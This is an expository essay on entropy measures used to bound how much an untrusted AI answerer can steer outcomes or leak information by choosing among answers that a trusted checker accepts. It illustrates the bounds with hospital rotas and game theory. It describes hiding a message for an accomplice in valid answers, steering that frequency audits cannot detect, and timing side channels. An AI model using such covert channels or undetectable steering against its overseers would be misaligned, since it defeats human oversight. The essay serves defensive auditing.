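# Measuring how much choice an adversarial answerer has: Hartley, Shannon, min-entropy and guessing entropy

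## An answerer with many valid answers, and four measures of its choice

Information theory and cryptography supply several measures of how much choice goes into picking one item from a set. Telegraph engineers and code-breakers used them first. A newer use is for questions with many correct answers, where an AI system that nobody fully trusts gives one answer and a trusted procedure confirms that it is correct. The system can still choose which of the correct answers to give, and the measures quantify this choice, usually in bits, where one bit is the choice between two equal options.

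For example, a hospital ward needs one doctor on call on each of ten nights. Two qualified doctors are free each night, a different pair every time, and the only rule is that one of them must take the shift. A short program can test any proposed rota against this rule, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rotas pass. The program doesn't distinguish between them, so whoever draws up the rota decides, with no further check, which doctor is on the ward on the night of an inspection. They could also use the ten choices to encode a ten-digit binary number for an accomplice who knows how to read it.

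Proofs also leave the answerer room to choose. Lean, a program that verifies formally written mathematics, accepts any correct proof of a theorem, and two correct proofs can differ in their lemmas, the order of their steps or just their variable names. People now use Lean to check mathematics that AI systems produce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents arguments that an AI system generated, with Lean proofs that OpenAI's staff helped to write. Quartz (2026) reported that the released files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. The number of acceptable proofs is finite only if someone caps their length, since anyone can keep adding harmless steps to a correct proof.

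The *answerer* is the untrusted system that picks the answer, and the *checker* is the trusted procedure that accepts or rejects it. A question has N *valid answers*, which are the answers the checker would accept. *Steering* means choosing among valid answers to change what happens afterwards, as with the doctor and the inspection. Throughout, the checker works perfectly, accepting every valid answer and nothing else.

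Three of the four measures also use probabilities. We number the valid answers from 1 to N, with the most probable first, and write pᵢ for the probability that the answerer gives answer i, so p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_N. Logarithms are to base 2, and an answer with probability zero adds nothing to the sums below.

### Log-count

The oldest measure does without probabilities. The *log-count*, or Hartley measure, is

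log₂ N,

the logarithm of the number of answers available. For the rota it is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, one for each night.

Ralph Hartley, an engineer at the Bell Telephone Laboratories, published his measure in *Transmission of Information* (1928). He wanted to compare telegraphs, telephones and picture transmission on physical grounds, regardless of what the messages mean to their recipients. leolca's blog post *Quantitative Expression for Information* (2010) reprints the derivation. A sender makes n selections, each from s distinguishable symbols, so there are sⁿ possible sequences. Hartley considered using this count as the measure but rejected it because it grows exponentially with message length, whereas a telegraph can transmit each ten-word message as easily as the one before. He therefore required a quantity proportional to the number of selections, H = Kn, where the constant K depends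 on s.

K follows from the further condition that two systems with the same number of possible sequences must get the same score. If s₁ raised to the power n₁ equals s₂ raised to the power n₂, then n₁ log s₁ = n₂ log s₂, and by the condition K₁n₁ = K₂n₂. Both equations hold for every such pair only when K is proportional to log s. Hence H = n log s, or log sⁿ. Hartley's own example was the Baudot printing telegraph, in which each character consists of five selections between two current values. That gives 32 possible characters and 5 log 2 of information per character, or 5 bits in modern units. The rota has the same form, with ten selections instead of five.

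Hartley's sender is a person who chooses symbols freely. The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley* quotes a passage in which the sender "mentally selects a particular symbol" and so eliminates every other symbol he might have chosen. Hartley also considered this freedom in codes whose characters have unequal lengths. He pointed out that a sender who may choose any character at any time may choose the longest one every time. An engineer who wants to plan for a smaller length therefore has to restrict the sender's choices.

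### Shannon entropy

Some messages are far more common than others, and the log-count is blind to this. *Shannon entropy* takes it into account:

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + … + p_N log₂(1/p_N).

The term log₂(1/p) is larger for less probable answers. It is 1 bit for an answer with probability 1/2 and 10 bits for an answer with probability 1/1,024. Shannon entropy is the average of this term over the answers the answerer gives.

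Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited Hartley with the logarithmic measure and extended the theory to cover, among other things, how the statistical structure of messages can shorten their transmission. Telegraph codes had long used that structure by giving E, the most common letter in English, the shortest signal, a single dot. Shannon modelled the source of messages as a random process with known probabilities and sought a measure of how much "choice" each selection involves. He required the measure to vary continuously with the probabilities and, when the options are equally likely, to grow with their number. He also required that if one choice is broken down into two successive choices, the measure of the original choice be the weighted sum of the measures of the parts.

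Shannon illustrated the last requirement with three options of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can pick among them directly, or first toss a fair coin between the first option and the other two and then, if the coin selects the other two, choose between them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both methods give the same final probabilities, so their totals must agree. The direct choice comes to about 1.46 bits, and the staged one to 1 bit for the coin toss plus half of 0.92 bits, since the second choice is needed only half the time. Shannon proved that only the formula above, up to a choice of unit, meets all three requirements. But he thought the definition's real justification lay in its consequences, which for him concerned how many symbols an efficient code needs.

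### Min-entropy

*Min-entropy* depends on the most probable answer alone:

H_min = log₂(1/p₁).

If the likeliest answer has probability 1/8, the min-entropy is 3 bits, whatever the other probabilities are.

The measure belongs to a family that the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced for reasons internal to mathematics. Among the postulates that single out Shannon's formula is one about breaking a choice into stages. Rényi (1961), in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, examined what happens if one keeps only a weaker property, namely that the entropies of two independent experiments add up. Many other formulas then qualify, among them the entropy of order α,

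H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + p_N^α),

for any positive α other than 1. As α approaches 1 the expression approaches Shannon entropy. Rényi traced the difference to the type of average: Shannon entropy is the ordinary weighted mean of log₂(1/p), and the other members of the family replace it with an exponential mean. The larger α is, the more the most probable answers dominate.

Min-entropy is the limit of the Rényi family as α grows without bound, as *Probabilistic Information Flow* (Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, 2010) sets out in its survey of these measures, although Rényi did not single it out. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term, p₁^α, and at most N times that term. So for α above 1, H_α is at most (α/(α − 1)) log₂(1/p₁) and is below that bound by at most (log₂ N)/(α − 1). As α grows, this gap tends to 0 and α/(α − 1) tends to 1, so H_α tends to log₂(1/p₁).

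At α = 0, the other end of the family, every answer with positive probability contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so H₀ is the logarithm of the number of answers that the answerer sometimes gives. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, calls H₀ by its common name, max-entropy. It equals the log-count only if the answerer gives every valid answer a positive probability. If the answerer only ever uses two of the 1,024 rotas, the max-entropy is 1 bit, but the log-count is still 10 bits.

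In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) proposed using min-entropy in this area of computer security, which measures how much a system's outputs reveal about its inputs or are influenced by them. He considered an attacker who gets one guess at a secret. The best guess is the most probable value, which is correct with probability p₁. Smith called this probability the secret's vulnerability, and the min-entropy is log₂(1/p₁) bits. He acknowledged that researchers on anonymous communication had already used min-entropy in a similar way.

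### Guessing entropy

An attacker may also have unlimited attempts. *Guessing entropy* is the expected number of guesses that someone needs to hit the answer when guessing in order of probability:

G = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + … + N·p_N.

Massey's *Guessing and Entropy* (1994) considers a cryptanalyst who has narrowed down the possible secret keys and must now try them one at a time. The search is shortest on average when the keys are tried from most to least likely. Massey wrote E[G] for the expected number of tries and investigated whether Shannon entropy bounds it. Smith and other later writers call E[G] "guessing entropy".

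Despite its name, guessing entropy is measured in guesses, not bits. It ranges from 1, when the answerer always gives the same answer, to (N + 1)/2, when all N answers are equally likely and the search goes halfway down the list on average. For the rota, the maximum is 512.5 guesses.

### The order of the measures

The three measures in bits always stand in the same order:

min-entropy ≤ Shannon entropy ≤ log-count.

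The left-hand inequality holds because Shannon entropy is the average of the values log₂(1/pᵢ). No answer is more probable than the first, so each of these values is at least log₂(1/p₁), which is the min-entropy. Their average is therefore at least the min-entropy.

For the right-hand inequality, subtract the log-count from the Shannon entropy. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the difference is the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/(N pᵢ)) over the answers that have positive probability. The natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1. Applying this to each term, with x = 1/(N pᵢ), shows that the difference is at most

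(1/ln 2) × (k/N − 1),

where k is the number of answers with positive probability. Since k cannot exceed N, the bound is zero or negative, and Shannon entropy never exceeds log₂ N.

If the answerer gives all N valid answers with equal probability, then p₁ = 1/N and all three measures equal log₂ N. The second half of the argument shows that this is the only case in which they are all equal. The difference between the log-count and Shannon entropy is zero only when k = N and every x is exactly 1, which means that every pᵢ is 1/N. For any other distribution, Shannon entropy is strictly less than the log-count, and min-entropy is at most Shannon entropy.

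Guessing entropy does not fit into this chain, even after taking its logarithm. In the example below, the logarithm of the guessing entropy is about 2.6, more than ten times the Shannon entropy.

### Baseline and entropy deficiency

An honest rota can also lead to an unlucky outcome, so judging the harm from steering requires a standard of comparison. The *baseline* is the distribution of answers against which we compare harm. Unless stated otherwise, it is uniform over the valid answers, so every answer the checker would accept is equally likely. A hospital could choose a rota this way by tossing a coin for each night. The baseline does not describe how the answerer behaves.

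*Entropy deficiency* measures how far the answerer departs from that lottery. It is the log-count minus either the Shannon entropy or the min-entropy of the distribution the answerer uses. By the inequalities just proved, both versions are nonnegative, and the min-entropy version is at least as large as the Shannon version.

Rényi's paper also defines the information gained when one distribution replaces another, which gives a way to interpret both versions of the deficiency. At order 1, this gain is the sum of qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ), where the p's are the old probabilities and the q's the new ones. If the old distribution is the uniform baseline, every pᵢ is 1/N and the sum equals log₂ N minus the Shannon entropy of the new distribution. The Shannon deficiency is therefore the average, over the answers given, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's actual probability and its probability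 under the lottery. When the order grows without limit, as before, the average becomes a maximum, so the min-entropy deficiency is the logarithm of the largest ratio. A min-entropy deficiency of 3 bits means that the most likely answer is 8 times as likely as it would be in the lottery.

Shannon's paper already included a measure similar to the first version. He defined the redundancy of a source as 1 minus the ratio of its entropy to the maximum possible with the same symbols. This redundancy equals the Shannon deficiency divided by the log-count. He estimated it at roughly 50% for ordinary English, counting only statistical structure that spans up to about eight letters. He concluded that a writer of English chooses about half of the text freely and the language determines the rest.

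### An example with 1,024 answers

Suppose that in 99% of cases the answerer produces the rota that takes the first-listed doctor every night. It spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 1,023 rotas, so each of those has a probability of one in 102,300.

The log-count is still 10 bits. The usual rota contributes 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, to the Shannon entropy, and the others together contribute 0.01 × log₂(102,300), or about 0.166 bits. The total is about 0.18 bits, more than nine tenths of it from rotas that together turn up only 1% of the time. The min-entropy is log₂(1/0.99), about 0.014 bits. A guesser who tries the usual rota first is right at once 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, the answer is equally likely to be in any later place on the list, so finding it takes 513 guesses on average. The guessing entropy is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 513, or about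 6.1 guesses.

Measured against the lottery, the Shannon deficiency is about 9.82 bits. The min-entropy deficiency is about 9.99 bits, because the usual rota is about 1,014 times as likely as it would be in the lottery.

Other habits over the same 1,024 rotas give quite different figures, except in the first column:

| How the answerer chooses | Log-count (bits) | Shannon entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) | Guessing entropy (guesses) |
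|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the usual rota | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The usual rota 99% of the time, the others evenly | 10 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 6.1 |
| The usual rota half the time, the others evenly | 10 | 6.0 | 1 | 257 |
| All rotas equally often | 10 | 10 | 10 | 512.5 |

The third row shows how much the measures can differ for the same answerer. Its Shannon entropy is 6.0 bits, the same as for an even choice among 64 rotas, but a guesser with one try would be right half the time.

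Apart from the log-count, these measures were developed from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't make the choice. Shannon's engineer designs a code for messages from a random source. Alvim and colleagues describe the security uses in terms of an adversary who asks yes-or-no questions to identify a value that chance has already fixed. The adversary asks one question about a single value for min-entropy, repeated questions of that form for guessing entropy, and questions about groups of values for Shannon entropy. With the rota, the party to worry about is the answerer, which makes the choice itself. Its record of 99% describes what it has done so far, and unless something holds it to that record, it can choose any of the 1,024 rotas on the night that matters. An auditor who reports 0.18 bits and one who reports 10 bits have both calculated correctly, but without such a constraint, the 10-bit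 figure is the one that describes what the answerer could do.

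## Deciding what the number has to guarantee

The right figure for the rota could be 0.18 bits or 10 bits, depending on what the auditor wants to rule out. Before calculating anything, the auditor has to decide whether the concern is information leaking from the answerer or the effects of the answers, who sets the probabilities, and whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be worse.

### Leakage and influence

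An answerer can use its choice among valid answers to pass on something it knows (*leakage*), as with the ten-digit number hidden in the rota. It can also use the choice to change what happens next (*influence*), as when it decides which doctor is on the ward during the inspection.

The same ten free choices can be used to calculate both leakage and influence, but the two calculations need different inputs. Leakage depends on the secret and on what the reader already knows. There are eight main blood groups, so a rota that reveals a patient's blood group leaks at most 3 bits on average, and less if the reader knows that some groups are more common than others. Influence is limited by the number of different outcomes the answerer can cause, and calculating it doesn't require a secret or a reader.

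Most research on quantitative information flow, the area of computer security in which Smith proposed min-entropy, concerns leakage. Clarkson and Schneider's *Quantification of Integrity* adapts measures of leakage to measure influence. In their model, a trusted user and an untrusted attacker both supply inputs to a program, and the user reads a trusted output. *Contamination* is the amount of information the user learns about the attacker's input by observing the trusted inputs and outputs. They compute it as mutual information, which is the average drop in the Shannon entropy of one quantity when another becomes known. A standard measure of leakage is the mutual information between secret inputs and public outputs, given the public inputs. Replacing "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted" turns this into contamination.

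Their example is a program that takes one bit from the user and one from the attacker and outputs their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose both bits are fair coin tosses. If the user supplies a 1 and sees a 1 come out, the attacker's bit must have been 0. When the user supplies a 1, the probability that the attacker's bit is 0 and the output is 1 is 1/2. If the output were independent of the attacker's bit, that probability would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit, so the attacker's whole bit has reached the output.

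Clarkson and Schneider distinguish contamination from *suppression*, which is information that should be in the output but isn't. Someone who sees only the XOR learns nothing about the user's bit, so if the program is supposed to repeat that bit, it also suppresses 1 bit. A single output bit can show 1 bit of each because contamination measures what the attacker puts in, while suppression measures what gets lost. A program that outputs the user's bit and the attacker's bit side by side has contamination without suppression, even if the user ignores the attacker's half. If a program instead combines the user's bit with random noise, without attacker input, there is only suppression.

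Contamination is the relevant measure for questions with many valid answers, because suppression requires one correct output for each input. Clarkson and Schneider impose this condition on the specification and leave specifications that call for a random output to future work. The rule for the rota allows 1,024 correct outputs, so an answerer can put ten bits of its own into a correct rota. Contamination counts those bits regardless of their effect, so the choice for the seventh night adds 1 bit whether or not the inspectors come that night. The total therefore limits how finely the answerer can select an outcome but does not measure how bad the outcome is.

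### Who sets the probabilities

The XOR program has 1 bit of contamination because the attacker tosses a fair coin. If the attacker has always sent 0, and we use that as the distribution, the formula gives 0 bits, although the attacker can send a 1 at any time. Clarkson and Schneider suggested that the maximum over all input distributions should be the highest rate at which an attacker can contaminate the output, but they did not pursue this. Newsome, McCamant and Song used no distribution and counted the outputs an attacker can produce.

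Probabilities can come from nature, from a trusted randomiser or from the answerer. In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) give an example from nature, in which a young person is likely to be at a popular bar on a Saturday night. Past data are a reasonable guide because young people don't choose their bars to defeat the estimate. If the hospital draws up the rota by tossing coins, the probabilities come from the coins, which staff can test, and the entropy will still be 10 bits next month. When the answerer chooses, its past frequencies don't guarantee that the probabilities will stay the same.

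Clarkson and Schneider also considered a user who has only a belief about how the attacker picks its input. They measured how much more accurate the belief becomes after the user sees the output. They proved that this improvement equals the contamination on average if the attacker draws its input from exactly the distribution the user has in mind, which a strategic answerer has no reason to do.

Evidence can also fail to correct a wrong belief. *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, 2016) describes an observer who believes that a secret number between 0 and 3 is odd. The program outputs 1 if the number is 0 or 1, and 2 if it is 2 or 3. Each output is compatible with one odd number, so an observer who is wrong never finds out. In the paper the observer is the adversary, but an auditor who is mistaken about the answerer's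 habits may also never find out.

When no particular distribution can be justified, one can take the worst case over all of them. Hamadou and colleagues describe Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information over all input distributions, as this worst case. If the answer arrives exactly as the answerer gave it, the capacity equals the log-count, log₂ N, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the answers, and that entropy is highest, at log₂ N, when all N valid answers are equally likely.

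### Which direction is safe

Cryptographers usually measure the entropy of something a defender wants to keep secret, such as a password. Overestimating it is dangerous, so the cautious choice is min-entropy, the lowest of the three measures in bits. Alvim and colleagues point out that putting a thousand zeros in front of every password doesn't necessarily make the passwords safer, because their safety depends on how probable each one is. They also warn that Shannon entropy and guessing entropy can be arbitrarily high even when an adversary has a large chance of guessing the secret on the first try, a weakness Smith had criticised in Shannon entropy.

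When the answerer is untrusted, the entropy measures the adversary's own options. The dangerous mistake here is to underestimate them, so the cautious choice is the highest figure, the log-count. The answerer that produces the usual rota 99% of the time has a min-entropy of 0.014 bits. That is low enough to show that the hospital shouldn't use the rota as a password, but it badly understates how much choice the answerer has.

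This reversal makes some sound cryptographic habits unsafe. Password estimates sensibly give little credit for values that people rarely choose, because an attacker will try the common ones first. But an adversarial answerer may be saving a rarely given rota for the inspection. Small samples cause a similar problem, because a log of past answers contains only options the answerer has already used. The number of distinct answers in the log is therefore a lower limit on N. Using that limit is prudent when the entropy protects a secret, but it can dangerously understate what an adversary can do.

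Low entropy can be a sign of steering. An answerer that gives the same harmful rota every time has an entropy of 0 bits and an entropy deficiency of 10 bits, the largest possible deviation from the lottery. The cautious version of the deficiency uses min-entropy, which gives the larger value. But even that version can be zero for an answerer that does harm every time, if the auditor calculates it from overall frequencies.

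### Uniform frequencies that hide steering

A weekend rota assigns one doctor to each of two nights, chosen from the two available that night, so there are four valid rotas. A patient on the ward has a rare condition that exactly one of the two available doctors knows how to treat each night. A rota is harmful if it picks the other doctor on both nights. Which doctors know the treatment depends on the patient, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. A different one of the four possible answers is therefore harmful in each of the four situations.

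The lottery picks the harmful rota with probability 1/4. Suppose instead that the answerer has read the patient's notes and always picks the harmful one. Each situation occurs on a quarter of weekends, so each rota also turns up on a quarter of weekends. An auditor who works from these frequencies gets 2 bits for both Shannon entropy and min-entropy, and a deficiency of 0 bits. The lottery would give the same figures, even though this answerer harms the patient every time.

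Within any one situation, however, the answerer gives a single rota with probability 1, so the entropy is 0 bits, the deficiency is 2 bits and harm is 2² = 4 times as likely as in the lottery. If the situations are independent from one weekend to the next, a log of the answers has exactly the same distribution as a log of coin tosses, so no statistical test on the answers alone can detect the steering, however long the log.

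Using overall frequencies favours the answerer, because knowing more about the circumstances can lower the average Shannon entropy of the answers but never raise it. If every situation has four valid answers, the Shannon deficiency calculated from overall frequencies is therefore at most the average deficiency within the situations.

The relevant distribution is conditional on everything the answerer knows, including the patient's notes, the date, earlier questions and anything it can infer about who is asking. Some steering is possible even with partial knowledge. If the answerer knows only which doctor can treat the patient on the first night, two situations remain possible, each with its own harmful rota, and the answerer picks between those two rotas at random. Each rota again turns up a quarter of the time overall, but given what the answerer knows, the entropy is 1 bit, the deficiency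 is 1 bit, and the probability of harm is 1/2, twice that of the lottery.

Quantitative information flow has a formula for the most that such an adversary can achieve. Alvim and colleagues describe an adversary who chooses an action and receives a gain that depends on the action and on a value that chance has fixed. The formula takes the highest expected gain any action offers after each possible observation, then averages these gains over the observations. Here the actions are the rotas, the value is the situation, and the gain is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The result is 1/4 for an answerer that knows nothing about the situation, 1/2 for one that knows about the first night, and 1 for one that has read the notes. The formula doesn't use the answerer's past frequencies.

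An auditor can rarely list everything an answerer knows, and the answerer may use a fact the auditor missed. Without a complete list, or some outside control on how the answerer chooses, the auditor cannot guarantee from any record of frequencies that the deficiency is below the log-count.

### When both sides choose strategically

Game theory lets us treat the answerer's distribution as a decision. In *Information Leakage Games*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) observed that most work on quantitative information flow considers only passive attackers, who watch a system without interfering. In their games, a defender chooses which program will process a secret, and an attacker chooses one of the program's inputs and then sees the output. The attacker's payoff measures how exposed the secret now is, for example by the probability of guessing it in one try, and the defender tries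 to minimize this payoff.

The defender and the attacker benefit from randomness in different ways. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with two oracles, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. Either is perfectly informative to someone who knows which one is speaking, but if a hidden coin toss decides which oracle replies, the reply carries no information. A defender who picks the program at random and hides the choice can reduce what the attacker learns in the same way. The attacker always knows its own choice, so its payoff from mixing two inputs is the average of their separate payoffs. The payoff is therefore convex in the defender's probabilities and linear in the attacker's. From this, Alvim and colleagues prove that every such game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

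One of their games uses the XOR program again. The secret is a fair bit, and the defender runs either the XOR of the secret and the attacker's bit or its opposite. An attacker who knows which program ran can always work out the secret. If the defender runs the first program with probability p and hides the choice, the attacker guesses correctly with probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. The defender does best with p = 1/2, which gives the attacker an even chance. The attacker gets the same payoff from sending 0, sending 1 or mixing them in any proportion, so the Shannon entropy of the attacker's bit can be anywhere between 0 and 1 bit without affecting the outcome.

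The same holds for harm that depends only on the answer and the situation. If the answerer gives answer i with probability pᵢ and that answer causes expected harm hᵢ, the total expected harm is the weighted average of the hᵢ, which can't exceed the largest hᵢ. A malicious answerer can therefore do as much harm as possible by always giving the most harmful answer. Randomising can help it only against someone who reacts to its habits, such as an auditor who blocks a rota that has become predictable.

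How much each player can achieve also depends on who acts last. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, calculated this for a one-bit secret and two programs, numbered 0 and 1. The attacker's input is also 0 or 1. If the attacker knows which program ran and its input differs from the program's number, it learns the secret for certain. If both are 0 it learns nothing and guesses correctly half the time, and if both are 1 it guesses correctly two thirds of the time. With best play on both sides, the attacker's chance of guessing the secret is as follows:

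| Order of moves | Attacker knows which program ran | Attacker's chance of guessing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Defender first, attacker sees the choice | Yes | 1 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | Yes | 4/5 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | No | 5/7 |
| Attacker first, defender sees the choice | Yes | 2/3 |
| Attacker first, defender sees the choice and then randomises | No | 1/2 |

An answerer is usually in the same position as the attacker in the top row. It sees the question before it answers, and often it also knows the checker's rules and much of the situation. The attacker's best strategy in that row is always to choose input 1 for program 0 and input 0 for program 1. Given the program, the attacker's input has 0 bits of entropy, and the attacker always learns the secret.

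## Bounding the worst case by counting answers

A well-informed answerer can pick whichever valid answer does the most harm. An auditor can bound that harm without knowing the answerer's habits or what it has learned, using only the number of valid answers and the average harm from picking one uniformly at random.

### From average harm to worst harm

Let hᵢ be the harm that answer i causes, on any scale without negative values, such as money lost or the probability of an accident. The baseline lottery gives each of the N valid answers probability 1/N, so its expected harm is the average

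h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N.

The sum in brackets is therefore N × h̄. It has no negative terms, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum:

largest hᵢ ≤ N × h̄.

If the log-count is k bits, there are N = 2ᵏ possible answers, so choosing among them can multiply the baseline harm by at most 2ᵏ. The bound also holds for an answerer that randomises, because randomising does no more harm than always giving the worst answer.

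The bound also holds when harm depends on a situation that the answerer knows and the auditor doesn't. The inequality holds within each situation, so it still holds after averaging both sides over the situations. The left side is then the expected harm from an answerer that always knows the situation and picks the worst answer for it, and the right side is N times the expected harm of a lottery that ignores the situation. If N varies between situations, the bound holds with the largest N. The weekend rota reaches the limit exactly, because it has four valid answers and the answerer that had read the notes did harm four times as often as the lottery.

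The condition on negative values matters. Suppose one of two valid answers loses the hospital £100 and the other gains it £100. The average loss is zero, and a careless use of the bound would suggest that no loss is possible. The remedy is to measure harm from the best available answer. If m is the smallest hᵢ, the differences hᵢ − m are never negative, and applying the bound to them gives

largest hᵢ ≤ N × h̄ − (N − 1) × m.

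With N = 2, h̄ = 0 and m = −£100, the limit is £100, which is correct.

### When the bound is exact and when it is empty

The worst answer does exactly N times the average harm when every other answer is harmless. If several answers are equally harmful and the rest are harmless, the factor is N divided by the number of harmful ones. Suppose a ten-night rota does harm only if it puts the wrong doctor on the ward on the night of the inspection. Half of the 1,024 rotas do that, so steering doubles the risk, although the bound allows for a factor of 1,024. An auditor can use the smaller factor if they know how the harm is spread, but can't improve on the bound if they know only N and the average, because one answer might do all the harm.

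The bound can also exceed the greatest possible harm. When harm is the probability of an accident, it can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the baseline probability is below 1/N. If the lottery causes an accident one time in a million, 10 bits of choice raise the risk to at most about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, N is 1,048,576, so the bound is above 1.

A low log-count limits how much worse the answerer can be than the lottery, so it is reassuring only if the lottery's own risk is acceptable. If one of two valid answers is catastrophic, the log-count is only 1 bit, but the lottery leads to catastrophe half the time. The bound doubles that probability to 1, which is correct because an adversarial answerer can always choose the catastrophic answer.

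One way to estimate the baseline harm is to run the lottery. Trusted staff draw valid answers at random, use them and record what happens. After n harmless draws in a row, they can say with 95% confidence that the lottery's accident rate is below about 3/n. With 1,024 valid answers, the worst case is at most 1,024 times that rate. Three million harmless draws put the rate below about one in a million, so the worst case is at most about 0.1%. A thousand harmless draws only put the rate below about 0.3%, which gives a bound above 100% and so doesn't limit the worst case at all.

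In general, a clean trial bounds the worst case only if it has more than about 3N draws. If staff can recognise a harmful answer on sight, they would do better to look at all N. The trial is worth running when the harm from each answer depends partly on chance. Even then, the result covers only the situations that occurred during the trial, in the proportions in which they occurred, so it doesn't cover inspections if none took place.

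### Counting as a measure of freedom

Economists have also examined whether counting is a sensible way to measure choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, wanted to rank sets of options by the freedom they give the person choosing. They proved that three conditions leave counting as the only possible ranking. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the conditions and a short proof. In plain words, they are:

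- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom.
- A set of two options offers strictly more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

The proof first shows that sets of the same size tie, as with {a, b} and {c, d}. By the first condition, {a} ties with {c}, and adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and the same steps work for larger sets. If A has more options than B, some subset of A has the same size as B and ties with it. By the second and third conditions, A offers more freedom than that subset, and so more than B.

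Foster then weakened the conditions to see which one matters most. If adding a second option only has to avoid reducing freedom, just one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets tie. If the third condition is also limited to additions, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. All of these rankings still depend only on the number of options. Foster concluded that the first condition, which treats single options as interchangeable, is the key one.

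The main objection to counting comes from Amartya Sen, the economist whose work shaped much of this field, who argued that it ignores what the options are. Foster considers counting defensible if nothing else is known about the options. But once the chooser's preferences are known, he writes, ranking all single options equally amounts to assuming that their quality doesn't matter. By the count, a set of 1,024 harmless rotas gives the answerer 10 bits of choice and a set with one harmless and one disastrous rota gives 1 bit, although a hospital would much rather face the first set.

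The usual alternative in economics is to value a set by its best option, on the assumption that the chooser will take it. Foster briefly considers the case where a "mortal enemy" picks from the menu. The person affected would then judge the menu by its worst option, and extra options could only hurt. Foster sets this case aside because it no longer measures that person's freedom, but it describes a hospital with a hostile answerer. An auditor who knows the harm from every valid answer should therefore report the largest harm, but one who knows only the average harm needs the count.

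Foster also reports a result that favours counting when the chooser's aims are unknown. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed assigning a probability to each preference the chooser might have, then averaging the value of the best option over those preferences. If all preference orders are equally likely, this average can give the same ranking as counting. An auditor who has no idea what the answerer wants is in a similar position.

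### Which answers count as different

Counting also treats near-duplicates as fully separate options. Ryan's survey of this literature, *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012), describes how Pattanaik and Xu dealt with this in 2000. They started from a judgement about which pairs of options are similar, divided each set into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and counted the groups in the coarsest such division.

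An auditor can likewise group answers by their effect, treating two as the same if nothing later depends on which one the answerer gave. A rota in blue type and the same rota in black type usually count as one answer. But if an accomplice will see the printed sheet, the colour can carry a message, so the two versions count separately. Differences in wording, spelling and layout also count whenever someone who could act on them can see them.

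"Nearly the same effect" is a less reliable test than "the same effect", because similarity often doesn't carry over from one pair to the next, and Ryan's summary doesn't require it to. Delivering a rota at 9:01 instead of 9:00 may make no practical difference, and the same may be true of 9:02 instead of 9:01, but 600 such steps add up to ten hours. An auditor who merges each neighbouring pair ends up treating morning and evening as one outcome.

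Grouping also changes the baseline, which must be an average over outcomes if outcomes are what we count. Suppose harm occurs only if the less experienced doctor works all ten nights, which happens in one of the 1,024 rotas. Grouped by effect, there are two outcomes, harm and no harm, so the log-count is 1 bit. A lottery that gives each outcome an equal chance causes harm half the time, and the answerer can at most double that. A lottery over rotas causes harm once in 1,024 draws on average, while the answerer can cause it every time, so with that lottery as the baseline, 1 bit of choice would seem to multiply the harm by 1,024.

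The factor and the average must therefore refer to the same list. An auditor who keeps the lottery over single answers has to use a different factor for each group: N divided by the number of answers in the group. When the groups are the same size, as with the two possible doctors on inspection night, both methods give the same factor. When there are infinitely many valid answers, as with proofs of unlimited length, no lottery can give each an equal chance, so the auditor has to use a finite list of outcomes.

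The list must also include everything the answerer can do besides giving a valid answer. If it refuses, the hospital may fall back on last month's rota, and the answerer may prefer that. If it can deliver the rota in any of four hours and the hour matters, there are 4 × 1,024 combinations of rota and hour. With refusal, that makes 4,097 outcomes, or about 12 bits. If a log records the delivery time to the millisecond, anyone who can read it could distinguish 14.4 million different times over the same four hours. That is 23.8 bits, more than twice the 10 bits of choice in the rota. Releasing every rota at noon would remove the choice of delivery time.

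If the checker reports only that it rejected an answer, all invalid answers count as one outcome. But if a person reads the rejected text to find out what went wrong, each text that could affect that person counts as a separate outcome.

### Programs and proofs that pass

Researchers who study the variety of AI-written programs and proofs must also decide what counts as different. Most compare a sample of outputs rather than counting everything a checker would accept, and their definitions of "different" suit other purposes.

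Programs are easier to count by effect because one can run them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) generates every valid program in a formal grammar up to a maximum length, compares the programs' outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and keeps the shortest program for each distinct pattern of outputs. The number of programs kept is the number of behaviours. Limiting both the program length and the inputs made this exact count possible.

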